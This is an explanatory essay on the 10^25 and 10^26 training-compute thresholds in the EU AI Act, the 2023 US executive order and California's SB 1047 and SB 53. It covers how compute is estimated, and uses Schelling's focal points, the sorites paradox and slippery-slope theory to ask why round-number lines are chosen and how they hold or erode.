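# Round-number training-compute thresholds in AI law: focal lines, gaming and erosion

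## Training compute and the laws that draw a line on it

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one ten times higher, at 10^26, and California adopted the same figure in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). These thresholds classify models by how much computation was used to train them, regardless of what the models can do.

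Training compute is a continuous quantity, and nothing known about AI changes at either threshold. A model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations is practically the same as one trained with slightly more, yet only the second model's developer must notify the European Commission. This raises the questions of whether such an arbitrary threshold can hold and which models it will still cover after a few years of progress in AI.

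### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a fractional part. (The American rules also count whole-number, or "integer", operations.) Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with speed, because engineers rate chips in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Run at that speed for a week, the chip completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take some 53,000 of these chips.

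A developer can estimate the total before renting a single chip. A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve that prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four. Over a whole training run this gives

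C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula for large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

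6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 10 percent below the European threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would exceed it, at 1.02 × 10^25. The real models in the Commission's worked examples are far smaller. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

The other common method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve. For the H100, the A100's successor, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks. The Commission accepts either method, or any other, so long as the provider judges the estimate accurate to within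 30 percent. Deciding what to include in the total is harder. Heim and Koessler, for instance, would leave out the later fine-tuning that both the EU and California count.

### What the two numbers cost in 2024

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs at the two thresholds. Clark assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40 percent of a peak of about 2,000 trillion operations per second. At that rate, each chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69.4 million, while a run of 10^25 costs $6.94 million. Clark multiplied both figures by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures, which gives roughly $104 million and $10.4 million. On the older A100, at 80 cents an hour, a run of 10^26 would cost $119 million before that allowance.

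These sums illustrate costs in a particular year, and they change considerably with the assumptions. Clark's peak speed is for arithmetic in a coarse 8-bit number format. The Commission's figure of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers, and at that speed, with Clark's other assumptions unchanged, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer who trains in the 8-bit format reaches the legal line for half the money. Heim and Koessler also arrive at about $7 million and $70 million, but they call their rental price of $1.80 an hour rather optimistic, and they leave out salaries and all computing other than the final large run. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that is right, both lines have become cheaper to cross since 2024.

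### Why compute stands in for capability

Lawmakers wanted to identify the models that could do large-scale harm. Nobody can measure that capacity directly, especially before a model exists, so they needed a proxy.

The case for compute begins with scaling laws. Researchers have found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls so regularly as training compute grows that a developer can forecast the loss of a large run from a series of small ones. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures can do more harm.

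Each step in that reasoning holds only approximately. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Capabilities sometimes appear to jump while loss improves gradually, though this depends partly on how finely the tests measure them. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or power companies can withstand an attack. The scaling laws are patterns in past data that might not hold for a new way of building AI.

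The argument from timing is stronger. A regulator can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release. Compute can be estimated earlier, because a company has to budget for using thousands of chips for weeks. According to a recital to the AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles), providers plan and allocate their compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. A law can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting a half-finished model from theft. Cost also rises with compute, so the rules don't reach university groups and small firms as long as the threshold stays expensive to meet.

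Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. In their view, the safety measures a developer must take should then depend on tests of what each model can do. Heim and Koessler read both the European and the 2023 American rules as mostly following this pattern.

### The laws in outline

The rules differ in what they attach to the number, and two of the four below are not in force.

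| Rule | Line | Main effect of crossing it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttable presumption that the model belongs in the strictest class | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits | Vetoed 2024 |
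| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; second tier above $500 million in revenue | Public disclosures and incident reports; a published safety framework for the second tier | In force since January 2026 |

### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest class for general-purpose models is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* reproduces in its current form, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

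The Act defines those capabilities as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission reads this as a standard that moves as the best models improve, and says expressly that it is not a fixed level. Article 51 thus uses a fixed amount of computation as evidence that a model meets a changing standard. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial one, meant to capture the most advanced models.

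A provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, should estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The notification must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep tracking the total, because later training can raise it above the threshold.

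A provider can argue when it notifies the Commission that the presumption is wrong for its model. The provider bears the burden of proof and would normally offer actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. Safeguards do not count as grounds for exclusion, because in the Commission's view a model with good mitigations still poses the risk that they mitigate. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end from that moment, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25.

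Providers in the class must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep both the model and its physical infrastructure secure. They also lose the exemptions from some documentation duties that the Act grants to open-source models. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. General-purpose status alone brings only the basic duties of documentation and copyright policy.

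The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its changes included postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, but it did not change the compute threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, contains no amendments to the articles between 50 and 56. The Service Desk's consolidated version of Article 51 still shows 10^25, with no change marked. The omnibus also restated Article 97, which governs the Commission's power to alter the threshold by a "delegated act", a kind of secondary legislation. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically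 unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. Either body can also block a particular change.

### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", roughly the general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The companies had to report their training activities and how they protected them, who held the finished model's parameters and how securely, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The section set no standard that a model had to meet before release.

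The order required the Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until then, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order also placed a duty on owners of large computing clusters, with the threshold set by speed, at a capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data center with fast internal connections. Running at full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

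President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as one of dozens of revocations listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In June 2026 he signed an AI security order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It encourages companies to give the government 30 days of access to cutting-edge models before release and explicitly prohibits any licensing requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Federal policy therefore no longer includes the duty to report above 10^26, but state law still uses the number.

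### California

California's legislature first used the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill archived in AGORA's online collection of AI legislation as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A second threshold applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. On Clark's assumptions, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have set the effective threshold for training, and that threshold would have risen as computing became cheaper.

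Crossing it would have brought heavier duties than any other rule described here. Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, and required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

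SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the cost test. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model or has started to, so the term can cover a developer whose running total is still below 10^26, provided the developer intends to exceed it.

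Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also may not punish employees responsible for safety who report such dangers.

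The further tier, "large frontier developer", covers frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part in them. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from using its own models internally. Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General alone can sue to impose it. A smaller company that crosses the 10^26 threshold has disclosure duties but does not face this penalty for breaching them, although its employees can still sue over retaliation.

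California's compute threshold is part of a legal definition, whereas the European one creates a presumption. A developer therefore cannot avoid SB 53 by showing that its model is unremarkable, and the state cannot apply the law to a capable model trained with less computation. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure.

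Federal preemption and California's own move toward stricter rules could change SB 53's practical effect. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Moses reports that a US Justice Department litigation task force is targeting California's AI laws. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on kill switches, and in November his office announced next steps in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

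## Why some points on a continuum serve as stopping places

### One more operation

Philosophers have discussed the difficulty of drawing a line on a continuous scale since the fourth century BC. They call it the sorites paradox, after *soros*, the Greek word for heap. Schiffer explains in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness* that the original puzzle rests on the idea that adding one grain of sand cannot turn something that is not a heap into a heap. Each step seems undeniable, but repeating it enough times leads to the conclusion that no amount of sand is a heap.

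The same argument works for training compute. Nobody thinks a model trained with 10^20 operations, which a single A100 chip could perform in under four days, needs special regulation. If a model trained with some number of operations is safe enough to leave alone, so is a model trained with one more, and by repetition so is a model trained with 10^30. The argument also works in reverse. If a very large model is dangerous enough to regulate, so is a model trained with one operation fewer, and by repetition so is a model as small as a spam filter.

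Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Some hold that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is, while others hold that in borderline cases there is no fact to know. Neither view helps a legislator choose a number. A sudden jump in capability would not help much either. A model might abruptly acquire a dangerous skill at an identifiable moment in training, but the compute used by that moment would depend on the model's data, design and training method, so the boundary would apply only to that model.

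### Settling the matter by stipulation

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the philosopher of law Timothy Endicott describes how lawmakers routinely deal with borderline cases. Suppose that driving on bald tyres counts as careless. Losing one molecule of rubber doesn't make a tyre bald, so by the sorites argument no tyre ever goes bald and nobody can break the rule. Lawmakers therefore rarely prohibit "bald" tyres. They either set a minimum tread depth or use an abstract standard, such as a general ban on careless driving.

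A legislature can stipulate what will count, as it does when it sets a minimum tread depth for tyres. There is no exact depth at which a tyre becomes bald, but an inspector can check the legal minimum with a gauge. An abstract standard instead requires the people who apply it to develop a view of what it demands. Endicott argues that traffic law needs both kinds of rule, because careless driving takes too many forms for any single measurement. The EU's AI Act also combines them. Its abstract standard is "high-impact capabilities", and its stipulated measure of 10^25 operations serves as evidence that a model meets that standard.

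Vague standards and numerical thresholds both produce some arbitrariness. Endicott (1997) argues in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* that when the law is vague, courts often cannot decide a case simply by applying it, and cannot always treat like cases alike. A numerical threshold removes most of that uncertainty, but it guarantees that some nearly identical cases will be treated differently.

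That guarantee was at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100 of debt, but exempted mortgages on loans that matured within five years. Five of the nine justices struck the distinction down as arbitrary. They reasoned that two loans might be identical except that one was payable in 60 months and the other in 59. The majority would have let Kentucky vary the tax with the length of the loan, but objected to taxing one borrower and exempting the other entirely.

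Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in dissent that the law has to distinguish night from day and childhood from maturity, so somebody has to fix a point between them. Any such point looks arbitrary to a reader who forgets that there must be one, and a point slightly to either side might do nearly as well. Since logic cannot locate the point exactly, Holmes argued, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Justice Louis Brandeis, in a separate dissent, listed numerical lines that the U.S. Supreme Court had already upheld. A fire-inspection law covered hotels with 50 rooms but not 49, and an inspection law covered mines with six workers but not five. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, a person left $10,000 kept $9,700, and a person left $10,001 kept $9,600.96. Brandeis drew no distinction between round numbers and others, such as the six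 miners. In later decades the Court moved toward the dissenters' position on economic legislation.

Holmes's argument is a good defence of a line at 10^25 even though nothing special happens there, but it would defend 8 × 10^24 or 3.7 × 10^25 equally well. It also assumes an authority whose choice everyone must accept, so it doesn't explain why parties free to reject a line, or to press for a different one, would settle on any particular point.

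### Coordination without agreement

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) took up this question in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He begins with a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is making the same guess. Their best hope is a place so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to both. Schelling called such a place a focal point, and many later writers call it a Schelling point.

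Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he described as an unscientific sample of respondents. In one, players each named an amount of money and would receive it if everyone named the same amount. Of 41 people, 12 chose $1,000,000, and all but three named a power of ten. People trying to choose the same number as strangers therefore seem to favor powers of ten. But most of them still didn't choose $1,000,000, because there are many powers of ten to choose from.

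A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. One of Schelling's maps showed a single house and many crossroads. The 11 people who chose the house as a meeting place would all have met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Powers of ten on a scale of training compute are like the crossroads. Roundness narrows the choice to a short list (10^24, 10^25, 10^26, 10^27) but doesn't select one.

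Schelling was mainly interested in war, where enemies may need to observe a limit that they cannot negotiate. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other's troops in the Second World War, although Japan used it in China. The two sides in Europe could have settled on "gas only against soldiers" or "gas only in defence", and one of these rules might have suited them better. But either rule would have left open how much gas was allowed and where, while "no gas" settled both questions. In Korea, the two sides refrained from using atomic weapons at all, and Schelling doubted that they could have kept to a limit on the weapons' size.

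From such cases Schelling concluded that a tacit limit must differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree". This makes it hard to treat a compute threshold as a natural focal point, because a run of 10^26 operations differs from a run of 9 × 10^25 only in degree. The nearest equivalent of "no gas" would be no training at all. However, Schelling allowed that a parallel of latitude can serve when nothing better is available. The 38th parallel in Korea, which follows no river or ridge, is an example. American officers chose it in 1945 to divide the zones in which Soviet and American troops would accept Japan's surrender, and five years later it was a powerful focus for a stalemate.

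When people can talk, their bargains also tend to end at round numbers, equal shares, or the result of some earlier and perhaps irrelevant negotiation. Schelling writes that a car salesman who works out a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 "is fairly pleading to be relieved of $7.63". When governments negotiated their contributions to UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on a flat 1 percent of gross national product. Schelling admits that the United States also preferred this formula, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result came from the round number and how much from American power.

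### The first small concession

Schelling argues that a party to a negotiation may refuse to give up something trivial because the other side will draw conclusions from the concession. In most bargaining, there is a range of outcomes that each party would accept rather than have no deal, and each knows this about the other. Either party could therefore be pushed a little further from any point in the range. They can settle only at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat.

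Schelling's phrase for the case for holding an arbitrary point is "If not here, where?" If a negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent drops to 50, the other side can see why the retreat might end there. If the negotiator drops to 49, the other side will expect 48 next, because whatever argument justified the last step justifies another. The 1 percent matters little in itself, but by conceding it the negotiator removes any reason for the other side to expect firmness. Similarly, when an army falls back to a river, both sides can expect it to make a stand at the bank, but if it yields a mile beyond the river, no later stopping place is obvious.

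Suppose a developer plans a model that will use 1.1 × 10^26 operations and asks California to raise its threshold to 1.2 × 10^26. The change would exempt very few models. A legislator who supports the law might still refuse, because the next developer could make the same case for 1.4 × 10^26. Developers likewise worry that a cut to 9 × 10^25 could lead to further cuts. Each side resists a change it could easily accept on its own, because it can't see where the changes would end.

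The writer Scott Alexander (2012) illustrated this reasoning with a parable in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 percent less reluctant to commit murder. One pill would leave him almost unchanged, so the offer is tempting. Suppose he is comfortable with losing up to 5 percent of his reluctance. He takes five pills and stops. But the new Gandhi is comfortable with losing another 5 percent, so he takes five more, and this repeats until he goes on a murderous rampage. The original Gandhi can protect himself by swearing in advance to stop at five pills, or by giving his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander called such a precommitted limit a Schelling fence.

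The parable adds to Schelling's account by having each step change the judgement of the person who decides on the next one. A legislature's judgement can change in the same way as its members grow used to each new number. But nothing in the scale makes 95 percent stand out. Gandhi's tolerance determines where the fence goes, and the oath and the friend keep it in place. Alexander notes that Gandhi at 95 percent will be eager to put up a new fence at 90. The penalty he attached to the old fence stops him.

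One decision can make another more likely by making it cheaper, rather than by changing expectations or attitudes. This is among the slippery-slope mechanisms that the legal scholar Eugene Volokh distinguishes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). For example, once a state has built an office to receive reports on models above 10^26, extending the duty to models above 10^25 costs less than starting from scratch. A conspicuous number does little to prevent that kind of slide.

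Volokh also notes that slippery slopes can do harm even when no slippage occurs. *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, an instalment of his article on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a policy that would be best for society but fails because some of its supporters fear what it will lead to. Similarly, a company that could accept duties above 10^26 may fight them because it expects the legislature to lower the threshold later. A stopping place that both sides trust would therefore make some laws easier to pass.

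### Experiments on focal points and round numbers

Schelling's surveys were small and informal, and economists later tested the same idea under controlled conditions. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden examined whether people who are trying to match one another choose differently from people who are merely picking. They put the same questions to two groups of about 90 students each. One group could answer freely, while students in the other earned money for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. When asked for any positive number, the first group gave varied answers, with 7 the most popular at about 11 percent, while 40 percent of the second group wrote 1.

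The polling company YouGov also found a fondness for 7, which a third of Britons chose when asked to think of a number between one and ten. But 1 is a better choice when people are trying to pick the same number as each other, because it is the first positive whole number and there can be only one first. So a number that many people like is not necessarily the one they expect others to choose, and a legal threshold's value as a focal point would depend on those expectations.

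In these games the players did not care which answer they matched on. Parties to a dispute over regulation do care, and that can make matching much harder. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of players choose between the labels X and Y, and paid them only if their choices matched. When each player got $5 for matching on either label, most people chose X, and randomly paired answers would match 64 percent of the time. When one player instead got $5.10 for matching on X and the other got $5.10 for matching on Y, the rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected if both players chose at random.

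The same weakness may also appear in Schelling's own figures. When his respondents only had to match each other on heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two of them drawn at random would have matched about 76 percent of the time. In another version, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the payments. Heads then got 16 of 22 choices in one role and 15 of 22 in the other, so random pairs would have matched about 58 percent of the time. Schelling thought this was substantially better than chance, but it is only 8 percentage points above the 50 percent expected by chance.

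The players in these experiments could not communicate, whereas legislators, companies and foreign regulators talk to one another constantly. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often real negotiations fail. But they are a reason to doubt that being conspicuous is enough for a number to bring together parties that want different things.

Round numbers also affect people who have nobody to coordinate with. Pope and Simonsohn (2011), in *Round Numbers as Goals*, found that professional baseball players near the end of a season changed their behaviour to finish with a batting average just above .300 rather than just below it. They also found that high-school students were more likely to retake the SAT, an American university admission test, after scoring just under a round number than just over one. In a third study, people given hypothetical scenarios said they would put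 in more effort when they were just short of a round number. These findings are good evidence that people treat round numbers as goals, but weaker evidence about legal thresholds, because nobody in the studies had to defend a number against someone who wanted to change it.

### Sharp, round and public

A threshold of 10^26 operations has three properties that are easy to confuse. It is sharp, meaning there are no borderline cases once the amount of compute is known. It is round, because it is a power of ten. It is also public, meaning everyone concerned knows it and knows that the others know it.

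A threshold answers the sorites argument by being sharp, whether or not it is round. People who have the same figure for a model's training compute will agree on which side of the line the model falls. That figure is often an estimate, so a model can be hard to place even though the rule is exact. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^25 would be as sharp as one of 10^26, while a threshold of "roughly 10^26" would be round but not sharp.

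Whether a number is round depends on the unit and on how people write numbers. Engineers sometimes measure training compute in petaflop-days, the work done in a day at 10^15 operations per second. In that unit, 10^26 operations become about 1.16 million, which is not a round number. People who counted in powers of two might prefer 2^83, which is about 9.7 × 10^24, just below the European threshold of 10^25. A round threshold is useful in law mainly because people can remember it, repeat it without error and recognise it in another country's statute. It may also help in negotiation.

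Publicity allows many people to act on the same line. If a tax office audited every return that claimed deductions above $10,000 but kept the rule secret, the line would be sharp and round, but taxpayers couldn't use it to predict what the office or other taxpayers would do. When a legislature publishes a compute threshold, an engineer inside a company, a journalist and a foreign regulator can all refer to the same number, and each can expect the others to understand what crossing it means. A line can be public without being sharp, as with careless driving, which everyone knows is illegal although nobody can say exactly where it begins.

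### Would 3.7 × 10^25 work as well?

If publicizing a threshold is enough to coordinate developers, the roundness of the number might be irrelevant. If a legislature enacted a threshold of 3.7 × 10^25, every developer could read it in the statute and would know that the others knew it too, so they wouldn't have to guess at a focal point.

Schelling's work supports the objection that a stopping place need not be a round number. In one of his games, the players must all choose the same letter from a set of five, and Schelling imagines a sign on the wall telling anyone in doubt to choose R. R is no better in itself than K or W, but everybody should choose it because no other letter has a sign. The 38th parallel is a historical example, since 38 is a whole number but hardly a round one.

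The objection holds for ordinary compliance. Developers observe a threshold because a regulator can penalise them if they don't, and the penalty is the same whether or not the threshold is a round number. Roundness can matter only before a statute has set the number or when someone is trying to change it.

A round number can help parties agree on a threshold before a law is enacted. Suppose that companies, campaigners and legislators agree only that the line should lie somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27. Someone who proposes 3.7 × 10^25 will have to explain the 3.7, and each explanation gives the others something to dispute. The salesman's $7.63 is an example of the same problem. A proposal of 10^26 doesn't imply that kind of precision, so the parties can argue about the order of magnitude alone. But a tenfold difference in compute means roughly a tenfold difference in the cost of a training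 run, and parties with that much at stake may care more about where the line goes than about how simple it looks.

Roundness could also help jurisdictions settle on the same number when no common authority can impose one. A government that wants to match a neighbour's threshold can copy 3.7 × 10^25 as easily as 10^26, but an unrounded number looks like the result of a calculation about local conditions, which the second government might want to redo. A round number gives it less reason to do so. But roundness has not been enough to make the European Union and California choose the same threshold. Both chose powers of ten, and they still differ by a factor of ten.

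The strongest argument for a round threshold seems to be that it resists renegotiation. If the law said 3.7 × 10^25, someone could propose 4 × 10^25 as tidier, and a later reformer could propose 5 × 10^25. If the original number came from a formula, any new estimate of an input would be a reason to reopen it. With the line at 10^26, the nearest equally round numbers are ten times higher or lower. Anyone who wants 1.2 × 10^26 has to explain why the line should be there, and opponents can ask for that explanation without seeming unreasonable about a small change.

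Round thresholds have two drawbacks. The wide spacing between powers of ten discourages useful changes as well as small ones, so a legislature that feels bound to them may have to choose between a line that is clearly out of date and one that misses most of the models it cares about. A round number also lacks the defence that a derived number has. If a legislature had set 3.7 × 10^25 because models above that level had passed some published test of dangerous ability, its supporters could point to the test when asked to move the threshold, at least until newer models passed it with less compute. On balance, roundness probably makes a threshold somewhat easier to agree on and to keep, but the support for this comes from bargaining theory and from experiments in which people played for small sums, not from observing legislatures.

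### A manufactured line

Some focal points exist before anyone decides to use them. Both armies can see a river, and any soldier can tell the difference between poison gas and no gas. A compute threshold is a manufactured focal point that stands out because a legislature enacted it. No feature of the technology would otherwise lead people to it. Before any government had used the number, an engineer would have had no reason to pause when a training run passed 10^26 operations.

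A limit can last even if it is artificial. Schelling wrote about nuclear weapons when the physical effects of the smallest ones were becoming hard to distinguish from those of heavy artillery. Some strategists concluded that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons had lost its basis. Schelling replied that the basis was a tradition, a shared expectation that armies may not use nuclear weapons even where it would help them. The authority of a limit, he wrote, "is in the expectations themselves", whatever those expectations first attached to. By that reasoning, the 10^26 threshold can hold even though nothing changes at that number, because people can agree that it is arbitrary and still rely on it so long as they expect others to do the same.

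A limit that holds because people expect it to hold weakens when they begin to doubt it. Schelling thought that governments could erode the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons by acting as though they did not believe in it. He also thought that a single use of nuclear weapons in war might largely destroy it, since in the next war neither side could assume that the other still observed the limit. A legislature that moves its compute threshold under pressure runs a milder version of that risk. The new number is as clear and public as the old one, but everyone has seen the legislature give way, and a developer that dislikes the new number can cite the change as a precedent.

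A new threshold need not look like a retreat if the law has provided from the start for periodic revision by a known procedure, because the parties expect changes and have learned to rely on the procedure. A legislature can then replace one arbitrary figure with another without suggesting that any figure is open to bargaining.

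## How 10^25 and 10^26 were chosen and copied

### An example in a policy paper

The figure 10^26 appeared in a policy paper before any government used it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by a large group that included staff of AI companies, proposed safety rules for models with dangerous capabilities. The group wrote that one simple way to identify such models in advance would be to pick an amount of training compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". Elsewhere they suggested exempting models trained with less than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", to avoid doubt about whether the rules applied. Both passages give the number only as an example. The group did not think any broadly capable model of the time was dangerous enough to need the rules, so the threshold had to be higher than the compute used to train any existing model.

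Three months later, Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 as its interim reporting threshold. The order gives no reason for the figure, and the public record does not show whether its drafters took it from the July paper or arrived at it independently. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that research on scaling laws had convinced a small group of officials that computing power was central to AI. That explains why the administration measured compute, but not why it set the threshold at 10^26.

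The closest thing to a stated purpose is a second-hand account in a September 2024 ABC News article, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, which reported that people who had written such rules saw them as an imperfect way to separate the best existing systems from the next generation. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which is critical of compute thresholds, calls the order's figure arbitrary.

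### A tenfold cut in eight days

The European figure changed in the last days of bargaining over the AI Act. The Parliament, the Council of member governments and the Commission were negotiating the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues, and compute thresholds entered the discussion late. Google (2023) lobbied against them in October, arguing that tiers based on size, users, compute or data would fail to identify risk and would create loopholes. In November the Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. Germany and France, with Italy's support, were meanwhile trying to spare their own AI companies some of the regulation, as Kohn and van Neerven (2023) reported in *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?*

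*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the deal, gives the range under debate as 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold difference.

On 28 November 2023 the Council's presidency, then held by Spain, sent member governments a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It set the presumption of high-impact capabilities at 10^26, the same figure as the American order. It also counted a model as having a significant impact on the market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. By 6 December the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had 10^25 in the corresponding sentence and left the business-user test out of the article. The next day Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI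 systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that the negotiators had provisionally agreed on 10^25, with the number of business users now among the factors for case-by-case decisions. The negotiators concluded the whole deal on 8 December.

Neither draft gives a reason for its figure. At a press conference the following Monday, the Commission indicated that it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. The Commission also denied having particular companies in mind and left developers to work out whether their models were above the threshold.

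### GPT-4 between the two lines

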